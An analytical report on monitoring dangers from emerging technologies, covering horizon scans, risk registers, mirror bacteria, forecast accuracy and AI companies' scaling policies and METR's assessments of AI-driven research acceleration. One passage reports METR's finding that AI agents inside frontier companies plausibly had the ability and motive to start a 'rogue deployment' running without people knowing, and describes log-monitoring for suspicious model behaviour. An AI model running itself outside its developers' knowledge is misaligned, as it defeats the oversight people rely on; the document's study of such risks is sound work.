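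Monitors should also remember that some dangers give no warning. The −12.5 in the table results from treating a year without warnings as proof of safety. People who knew that their monitors could detect nothing would keep the ban and lose only the 1 they had spent.

Monitors can sometimes detect a danger that nobody foresaw, just as a smoke alarm can detect a fire whose cause nobody imagined. The Future of Humanity Institute similarly recommends systems for detecting new pathogens early, along with vaccines and antivirals that doctors could adapt quickly to an unfamiliar disease. Such systems help if the harm takes weeks to spread, but if an experiment could destroy everything at once, people would have to recognize the danger before the experiment began.

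Bostrom answers the objection by arguing that inventions may carry clues to their dangers. In his metaphor, inventions are balls drawn from an urn, and people cannot see a ball's colour before they draw it but may be able to feel something about it. Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction was such a clue, years before anyone could build a bomb. Today, a proposal to make a virus spread more easily between mammals is a clue that people can recognise without knowing anything about the finished organism. Such clues are most useful when the danger resembles a known one, which fits Parson's finding that familiar mechanisms of harm are easier to manage.

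To search for clues systematically, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, modelled on the "tech trees" of strategy games, in which a player must discover bronze before iron. Each branch would show what an invention depends on and what it makes possible, and analysts would then mark the branches that threaten civilization. He compares the task to repairing a car. The owner despairs at the tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic can find the fault using a simplified picture of how groups of parts work together. To extend the map beyond existing technology, Ćirković would use exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve.

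Ćirković anticipates the objection that the map would be impossibly complex. A technology that nobody has yet predicted probably has only faint links to present knowledge. Some threats might also arise from how societies use a technology, as when forged videos corrupt public debate, and these would be even harder to model. He answers that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte claimed that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković therefore puts the burden of proof on the sceptics.

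That answer is weak. Famous errors of pessimism show that some supposedly impossible things were possible, but they give no reason to think that this one is. The mechanic also has an advantage over the mapmaker, since somebody designed the car and many people have already repaired it. A successful, detailed map of unexplored routes to mass destruction would also be among the worst information hazards, because attackers could use it to decide where to look. Its owners would have to keep it secret from most of the scientists who could correct it.

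A partial map avoids some of these difficulties. It could cover a single field a few years ahead and mark features such as self-copying without giving instructions for producing them. Parson similarly calls for risk assessments that are more speculative than ordinary science but still disciplined. Assessors would ask how people might want to use a new ability, trace how it could do damage, and state how uncertain they are, without trying to prove that harm will occur. This approach seems more achievable than Ćirković's full tree, and it would probably raise the share of dangers detected, though nobody has measured by how much.

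### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The worked example assumes, as Arrow and Fisher did, that a year of waiting produces information. For many technologies this is only partly true. Doctors learn about a drug's rare side effects by giving it to many patients, and engineers learn how an AI system behaves by building and using it. MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, where knowledge grows with time, from learning by doing, where it grows as people scale up the technology. Learning by doing brings the benefits sooner but may spread a danger that nobody can reverse.

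*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) first considers the case where a firm learns only by doing. The firm develops a technology step by step and privately learns about its harms, while the regulator knows neither what the firm will learn nor how quickly. A tax on each further step can fail badly, because each step without a disaster makes the firm slightly more optimistic, enough to justify another step for the firm but not for society. This pattern is natural when harm comes in rare, extreme events such as an engineered pandemic, because everything looks fine until the event occurs. The best protection in the model is a hard limit on development, which the regulator may move as it learns more. Below the limit, the firm pays a fixed fee and can then experiment freely.

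*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two forms of learning. Its policy is an adaptive speed limit, which sets a maximum scale for the technology at each date and adjusts it as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow a treatment for 1,000 patients this year and 10,000 next year, but keep the limit at 1,000 if worrying results appear. The firm may always stay below the limit.

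They prove that such a limit gives society the highest expected benefit in the worst case, across all the ways the firm might learn and a wide range of firms' preferences. The proof first considers a firm that knows nothing beyond what the regulator knows. The best the regulator can do in that case is choose society's ideal path itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that path delivers. The regulator therefore sets the limit along this path. The proof then shows that a better-informed firm never makes society worse off. The firm is keener on risk than society is, so if it chooses to stay below the limit, it must have a reason to slow down that would persuade society too.

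A regulator may later want to abandon a policy that looks good today, and firms that expect this will behave accordingly. A second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace.

The guarantee rests on demanding assumptions. The model assumes that the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and that the regulator and the firm start with the same estimate of the probability that it is harmful. The guarantee therefore protects society against surprises in what the firm learns, but not against a starting estimate that is badly wrong, and nobody has a reliable estimate for a new technology. The model also assumes that there is one firm with no rivals abroad, and that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and impose a penalty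 large enough to stop it. The Oxford brief warned that conditions like these might not hold, because some groups could go undetected and some countries could refuse to cooperate.

The theorems also establish what form the policy should take, but not how strict it should be. If a small release of an organism could do as much damage as a large one, the best limit might be zero, in effect a ban, until waiting had produced enough reassurance. The limit might be generous for a technology whose harm grows gradually with use. Waiting can also give people time to develop vaccines or safety methods, a benefit the basic model ignores. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold when a harmful technology may become safe in this way, even if that is less likely at larger scales.

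They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. In hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. Irving has seen the same years of progress and wants a pause now. The earlier model gives a reason to be cautious about taking reassurance from those years, since a rare and extreme danger would also produce years without a disaster. To tell the two situations apart, monitors need signs that would appear before the disaster, and must decide in advance what those signs are.

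## How emerging technologies are monitored

In monitoring, somebody notices a sign of danger, assesses what it means and reports it to people with authority, who decide what to do and then act. Monitoring fails if any of these steps fails. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. They had noticed the problem, assessed it correctly and reported it, but managers decided to launch.

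Different organisations are often responsible for detecting, assessing and acting on the dangers of an emerging technology. University scientists may notice a danger, a parliamentary office may assess it, and only the company doing the work may be able to stop it. It therefore matters who holds the information, who may act on it, and what happens if they do nothing.

### An expert horizon scan, step by step

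Important new developments are hard to spot systematically because nobody knows where to look. Horizon scanning is a structured search by experts for developments that may matter later but attract little notice now. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) reported a scan of bioengineering, the use of engineering methods on living things, in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with a larger group in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*.

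| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from Britain and the United States | 38, from six continents |
| Issues, after merging duplicates | 70 | 83 |
| Issues on the shortlist | 34 | 41 |
| Workshop | Cambridge, November 2016 | Cambridge, October 2019 |
| Issues on the final list | 20 | 20 |

A scan begins with a call for issues. Each participant sent in two to five, which had to be plausible, little known and potentially important to society. They also had to be of similar breadth, because broad topics tend to score well but are too vague to guide a decision. For example, the organisers of the 2017 scan considered "dual-use research" too broad, a single symposium about a pause on gain-of-function experiments (which give a germ new abilities) too narrow, and the changing regulation of such experiments about right.

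Participants then scored every issue privately, on a scale up to 1,000, and noted whether they had heard of it before. Some people give high scores freely and others rarely do, so the organisers converted each score into a z-score:

*z* = (score − that person's average score) / (standard deviation of that person's scores)

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores spread. Suppose one participant's scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 300 with a standard deviation of 200. A score of 700 from either gives a z-score of 2, so the two scores count equally. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept roughly the top half.

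Before the workshop, the organisers assigned each shortlisted issue to two or three participants, who looked for evidence about it. In 2017 these investigators were generally not experts in the topic and had not proposed it. The 2020 scan called them "cynics". At the 2020 scan's workshop, which 25 of the 38 participants attended, the group spent about ten minutes on each issue. Whoever had proposed it had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken, which kept enthusiasts from shaping the discussion at the start. Participants did not try to reach agreement. After each discussion they scored the issue again, still anonymously, and the 20 issues with the highest average z-scores formed the final list.

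Discussion changed many participants' views. In 2020, 11 of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round of scoring.

Averaging participants' scores makes extinction risks harder to identify, because an idea that one person takes seriously and 37 find far-fetched will score badly. The 2017 organisers let participants rescue issues that were about to drop out, and participants kept two that way. In 2020 Kemp and colleagues secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the nine speculative proposals reached the shortlist and four reached the final list, far more than an average participant managed. This suggests that experts hold back odd ideas unless asked for them, although two people are a small sample.

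Participants in a scan look for novelty, so they pass over well-known threats, and they count opportunities as well as risks. The resulting list is therefore not a ranking of dangers. The 2020 list includes the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain, but also edible vaccines and replacement organs from pigs. The novelty is relative, since on average 69 percent of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list. A scan mostly carries knowledge from specialists to people outside their field. Kemp and colleagues suggest that later scans could concentrate on catastrophic risks.

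Nobody has a duty to respond to the list a horizon scan produces. Some scans have still influenced decisions. Wintle and colleagues mention one in Antarctic science that helped national programmes decide what to fund, though those funders were already looking for priorities. Funders and companies are less likely to act on a warning if doing so means giving something up.

### Assessment offices, risk registers and incident reports

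Technology assessment offices study a single technology in more depth than scans do and explain its likely effects to legislators. The best known was the Office of Technology Assessment, which the United States Congress created in 1972 and which produced about 750 reports. In 1984 it published the physicist Ashton Carter's study of President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter, who had access to secret information, concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw the study and the office refused, but the programme went ahead.

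Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, restored part of its function in 2019, and several European parliaments have had similar offices since around 1990. These offices can draw on published science and whatever companies choose to share. They usually study what legislators ask about, and a thorough study takes a year or more, so they suit technologies that develop slowly or have already attracted attention. Legislatures are not required to follow their advice.

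National risk registers list the emergencies that governments think they should prepare for. Britain has published one since 2008, based on a longer secret assessment. For each of the 89 risks in the 2025 edition, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural disasters and two years ahead for deliberate attacks. Each risk has a lead department that is clearly responsible for planning.

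The method works for floods and power cuts, but it has two weaknesses for emerging technologies. A danger ten years away falls outside the period, however severe. The scale for deaths stops at "more than 1,000", so a large industrial accident and human extinction would get the same score. The government now analyses slower, long-term risks separately.

The American law that defines existential risk as a risk of extinction also requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic and existential risks and to update the assessment every ten years. The research organisation RAND produced the first assessment in 2024, covering asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change and artificial intelligence. Updating it every ten years may be enough for asteroids but is much too infrequent for AI.

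Incident reports come from people who saw something go wrong, so they provide evidence that scans and registers cannot. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA. Pilots did not trust the aviation regulator, which could punish them, so the regulator funds the system but NASA runs it and removes the names. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which the regulator accepts because the reports reveal problems it would otherwise never hear of.

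In biology, American laboratories must report the loss, theft or release of organisms on an official list, but the rule does not cover accidents with unlisted organisms. In AI, a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine a company for hiding an incident only if it learns of the incident. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

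These monitoring systems all depend on incidents that have already happened. This works in aviation, where near misses are common, but not for a technology whose first serious accident could be an existential catastrophe.

### Mirror life, a warning before the technology exists

In December 2024, biologists gave an unusually early warning about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. In every known organism, for example, proteins are built mainly from left-handed units and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who gave the warning thought it would take at least a decade.

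Thirty-eight scientists, including two Nobel laureates, gave the warning in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science* accompanied by a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. The scientists feared that it could therefore infect people, animals and plants without meeting much resistance. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either, so it could spread through the environment and nobody could remove it.

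"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommends that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for work with that goal. It does not call for a stop to research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the lead authors, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project, which makes the warning more credible.

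Some biologists disagreed. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin compared the proposal to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror versions of biological molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is still far off and that fear of it should not hold back useful chemistry. How well such a bacterium would survive outdoors is also uncertain, because much of the food there has the wrong handedness for it.

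Zhu and the scientists who issued the warning disagree less than they seem to, since neither side is asking to build a mirror bacterium now. They differ mainly over how early in the research restrictions should begin. Restricting only the last step would preserve most of the benefits, but by then many laboratories may be able to take it. An earlier limit would be safer but would block more research. The comparison with the transistor seems weak because societies can survive and police cybercrime, but they might not survive the harm feared from mirror bacteria.

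Institutions responded quickly to concerns about mirror life, by the standards of science policy. In February 2025, scientists called for restraint at a meeting in Asilomar, California, where biologists had drawn up rules for gene splicing fifty years earlier. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, but neither its recommendation nor the meetings bind laboratories. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among its reasons for moving the Doomsday Clock forward and noted that the international community still had no plan to address it.

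In this case the people who understood the technology noticed the danger, assessed it and reported it themselves. Deciding what to do and acting on it are the weaker steps. Funders can refuse to pay for the work, which may be enough while it is expensive and only a few groups have the skills. But a privately funded laboratory unwilling to cooperate would probably face no specific legal barrier in most countries.

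The case also shows that horizon scanning for novel issues can easily miss an old idea that slowly becomes practical. Mirror life does not appear in the titles of the final 20 issues in either bioengineering scan, although *Wired* magazine had described the danger to a general audience in 2010.

### How AI companies tie test results to duties

The mirror-life scientists asked for a decision years before anyone could build the organism. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly rely on triggers instead. A trigger is an observable result, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act. Triggers are attractive because people can agree on a response while the danger is still hypothetical and nobody knows whose product it will affect. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have frameworks based on triggers.

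The most detailed public example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It is a table that matches dangerous abilities to protective measures. For instance, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon, the company will keep filters on the model's answers, control who may bypass them, and pay outsiders to look for ways around them.

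Separate columns of the table list what Anthropic plans to do by itself and the stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. The company says of the stricter measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, reasoning that if a careful developer pauses and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace. It makes some further commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

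The change angered some people who had taken the earlier policy as a promise to stop. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke commitments many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a leader of the rewrite accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that. Anthropic's reason is serious, but it applies to almost any voluntary trigger. The company that sets the trigger can change it, and is most likely to want to when obeying it would be expensive.

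The most important trigger in 2026 concerned AI systems that do AI research. If they speed up that research enough, every other dangerous ability could arrive before anyone is prepared for it. Anthropic considers this trigger met in either of two situations. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much to its research. Automation, and not just more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

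"Twice" the rate of progress here means two normal years of progress in one year. If a normal year makes training 9 times as effective, a year at twice the rate makes it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why a doubling of this kind is a late sign. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra estimates two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

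√(researchers' work × computing power)

With computing power unchanged, the pace of discovery doubles only if researchers get 4 times as much done, and triples only if they get 9 times as much done. By the time the trigger is reached, AI may therefore already be making individual researchers 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra's inputs are rough, but the argument is sound in concluding that researchers' productivity rises more than the pace of discovery.

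Watching the researchers directly should give an earlier warning, but that evidence is harder to trust. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI, reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people tend to judge their own speed badly. Tests of the models themselves are also losing value. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

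### METR's assessment and the threshold Anthropic met

For its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

METR studied research acceleration in greater depth at one company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there between mid-August and late October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

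In results published on November 5, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

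The trigger's threshold is 2, and the confidence interval includes values well below and well above it. The measurement can therefore show that progress has sped up a lot, but not whether it has passed the threshold, so whoever makes the decision has to use judgment. People with much the same evidence judged differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the November results as showing that it had.

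The public also received less information than METR did. In August, Anthropic told readers that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

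Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. An earlier review had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section*, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

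Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since details of how to speed up AI research are an information hazard if one worries about a race. Even so, outsiders must trust METR's summary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would show the evidence to people with legal authority without necessarily publishing it.

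Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the documents for its planned sale of shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the relevant passage. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 10 it reported having met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself.

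Acting on expectations is sensible because, as Zinner points out, test scores describe finished research. But expectations are harder for others to check than measurements. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans mainly to increase monitoring and protection. The company will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will also pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend), try harder to break its own safeguards, and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Later in November it delayed training its next model, which the trigger had not required.

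Anthropic keeps most of the authority over this monitoring. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board, and since April 2026 it has also been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. According to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters after the share sale. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

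No outside body has the specific job of enforcing Anthropic's policy. If the company ignored the policy's trigger, the trustees could replace directors, employees could speak out and customers could leave. California can fine a large developer that breaks the safety framework it publishes under state law, but Anthropic handles that requirement in a separate document.

### Government access before release

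The United States government gained a more direct role in June 2026, when President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so in principle a company that declines can still release its model.

The arrangement looked less voluntary that summer. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls (rules on supplying technology to foreigners) to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result is a licensing system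 in practice.

Officials under this system can see a model that outsiders cannot, and they have shown that they can stop its release, but they have not published what would trigger a restriction. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported that month in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Developers and the public therefore cannot tell which test result would lead to a restriction, or whether officials would apply the same standard to every company. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, sets a detailed public threshold but has no outside authority behind it.

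A check before release also comes too late for some dangers. It suits a model that might help a customer build a weapon, because the harm begins when customers get access. Research acceleration begins earlier, when a company uses a new model to help build the next one. A company could do that for months without releasing anything, so the 30-day period would not start.

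## How accurate past warnings and forecasts have been

Monitoring is worth its cost only if people can recognise a large enough share of dangers in advance (about 63 percent in the earlier worked example). Nobody has measured this share for threats to human survival. Researchers have instead checked old technology forecasts, followed up topics that experts picked out in a horizon scan, and re-examined warnings that critics dismissed as false alarms.

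### Forecasts of new technology

The measured accuracy of a forecast depends heavily on the scoring rule. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a strict rule that counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. For example, an event predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, and longer ones only 14 percent. Of nine features that might affect accuracy, only the forecasting method and the time span made a statistically significant difference. Fye and colleagues also found that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, so monitors cannot correct them by always adding or subtracting a few years.

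Kott and Perconti (2018), two managers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, found much higher accuracy with a looser scoring rule. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they assessed 81 predictions about warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. At least four of a panel of ten senior Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted if anyone in any developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use. The average score was 0.76.

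The difference between the two rules probably explains much of the gap between 14 percent and 0.76. Under the strict rule, a prediction made in 1996 about 2020 would fail if the technology arrived before about 2013. The Army laboratory counted early arrival as success, even if the technology already existed when the forecaster wrote. One of the 81 predictions was that mortar rounds would be precision-guided, and Sweden had fielded such a round by the mid-1990s. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction, which would have made some forecasts look worse than they were.

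In the Army study, predictions about sensors, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An older set of forecasts shows the same pattern. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communication. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Biology had no such trend at the time. The Army study also left out biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so its high average is weak evidence that forecasts about engineered viruses would be accurate.

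These reviews also count only technologies that somebody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation, since a country can suffer as badly from a weapon it failed to anticipate as from a wrong prediction. Forecasters could be right about all 81 technologies on a list and still give no warning of a dangerous one that was missing from it.

Horizon scans are meant to find neglected developments, and conservation scientists have checked the results of one. Their first global scan, in 2009, picked 15 little-known issues that might affect wildlife. *Ten Years On*, a later review of scientific papers and news coverage, concluded that five of the issues had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had a low effect and three had not emerged. The five included microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Eleven issues with at least moderate effects is a good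 result, given that the scan chose issues few people had noticed. However, a scan can itself prompt papers and news stories about its topics, and following up only the 15 chosen issues does not show how many important ones the scientists missed.

### Alarms that critics called false

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which authorities had ignored early warnings of harm. In the best-known case, a British factory inspector reported the damage from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not finish banning asbestos until 1999. The editors also invited industry to submit cases in which governments had taken precautions against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable ones.

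For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) searched publications for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and other works that accused regulators or the public of overreacting. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 to 95 percent, that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for those by national agencies, and only then at individual journal articles.

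| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulation followed | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy could create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, the use of radiation to kill germs in food, and a disease of American maize. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions.

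The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Four false alarms out of 88 cases is under 5 percent, but most of the other 84 cases were not confirmed dangers. If only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms are counted, one alarm in eight was false. If all 32 unsettled cases also proved false, the share would be 36 out of 64, or more than half. The evidence on some of them has already moved in that direction. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

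The requirement that a government acted also excludes some warnings that were plainly wrong. The claim that a childhood vaccine might cause autism began with a study of 12 children in 1998, and British vaccination rates fell although health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine. The claim does not count as a false alarm in the study of 88 cases because no government restricted the vaccine, but it still did harm. Neither the 88 cases nor the ignored warnings in the 2001 collection are a random sample, so they cannot be used to calculate which kind of mistake is more common. The 88 cases do show that lists of famous false alarms are unreliable, because critics had included real problems on them, including acid rain, global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer.

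The swine flu case shows how a reasonable decision can lead to a false alarm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. In the experience of the time, new strains had always led to major epidemics. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. The disease struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million others. The pandemic never came, and the programme and the lawsuits that followed cost more than $200 million.

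One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested a milder precaution, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The agency's director feared that distributing the vaccine after those signs appeared would take too long. In England, researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that mass vaccination was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

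### When a heeded warning looks like a false alarm

If people act on a warning and no harm follows, that doesn't show whether the precaution worked or the danger was never real. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, can also form compounds known to cause cancer. In 1978 the American government, without banning nitrites, told bacon producers to use less of them and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the reaction. Within a year of official checks beginning, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the harmful compounds. Two critics later listed the affair among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

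Vanston, in *Better forecasts*, says that the best forecasts often do not come true because decision makers prevent the predicted outcome. Vanston runs a forecasting consultancy and so stands to benefit from this view, but the point is correct. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also says that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. However, anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster.

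There are two ways to test whether precautions prevented a harm. The first is to check whether the mechanism behind the warning was real. Chemists measured the harmful compounds in bacon before the rules changed, and atmospheric scientists measured the loss of ozone. The second is to look at places that took fewer precautions. Before the year 2000, many governments and companies spent heavily on repairing computers that might misread the new date. Countries that spent much less also reported few serious failures, which suggests that some of the repairs were unnecessary. This comparison would not work for an extinction risk, because a country that ignored the warning could destroy the others too.

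### Expert reassurance about the atom and about AI

The atomic bomb is the clearest historical test of whether people can foresee a technology with unprecedented destructive power. Rutherford had a sound reason for dismissing atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933. Physicists then fired protons at atoms, and so few hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard thought of using neutrons instead. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them, and if each split nucleus released two more neutrons, the reaction could sustain itself.

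Szilard had found the mechanism, but he did not know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium only at the end of 1938. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark, and the first bombs fell in August 1945. Szilard, an outsider, had a correct warning twelve years before the weapon existed, while Rutherford, the leading authority, saw no prospect of it. A government that relied on Rutherford would have missed the danger, but in 1933 it would have had no easy way to tell Szilard from the many other people with bold ideas about atomic energy.

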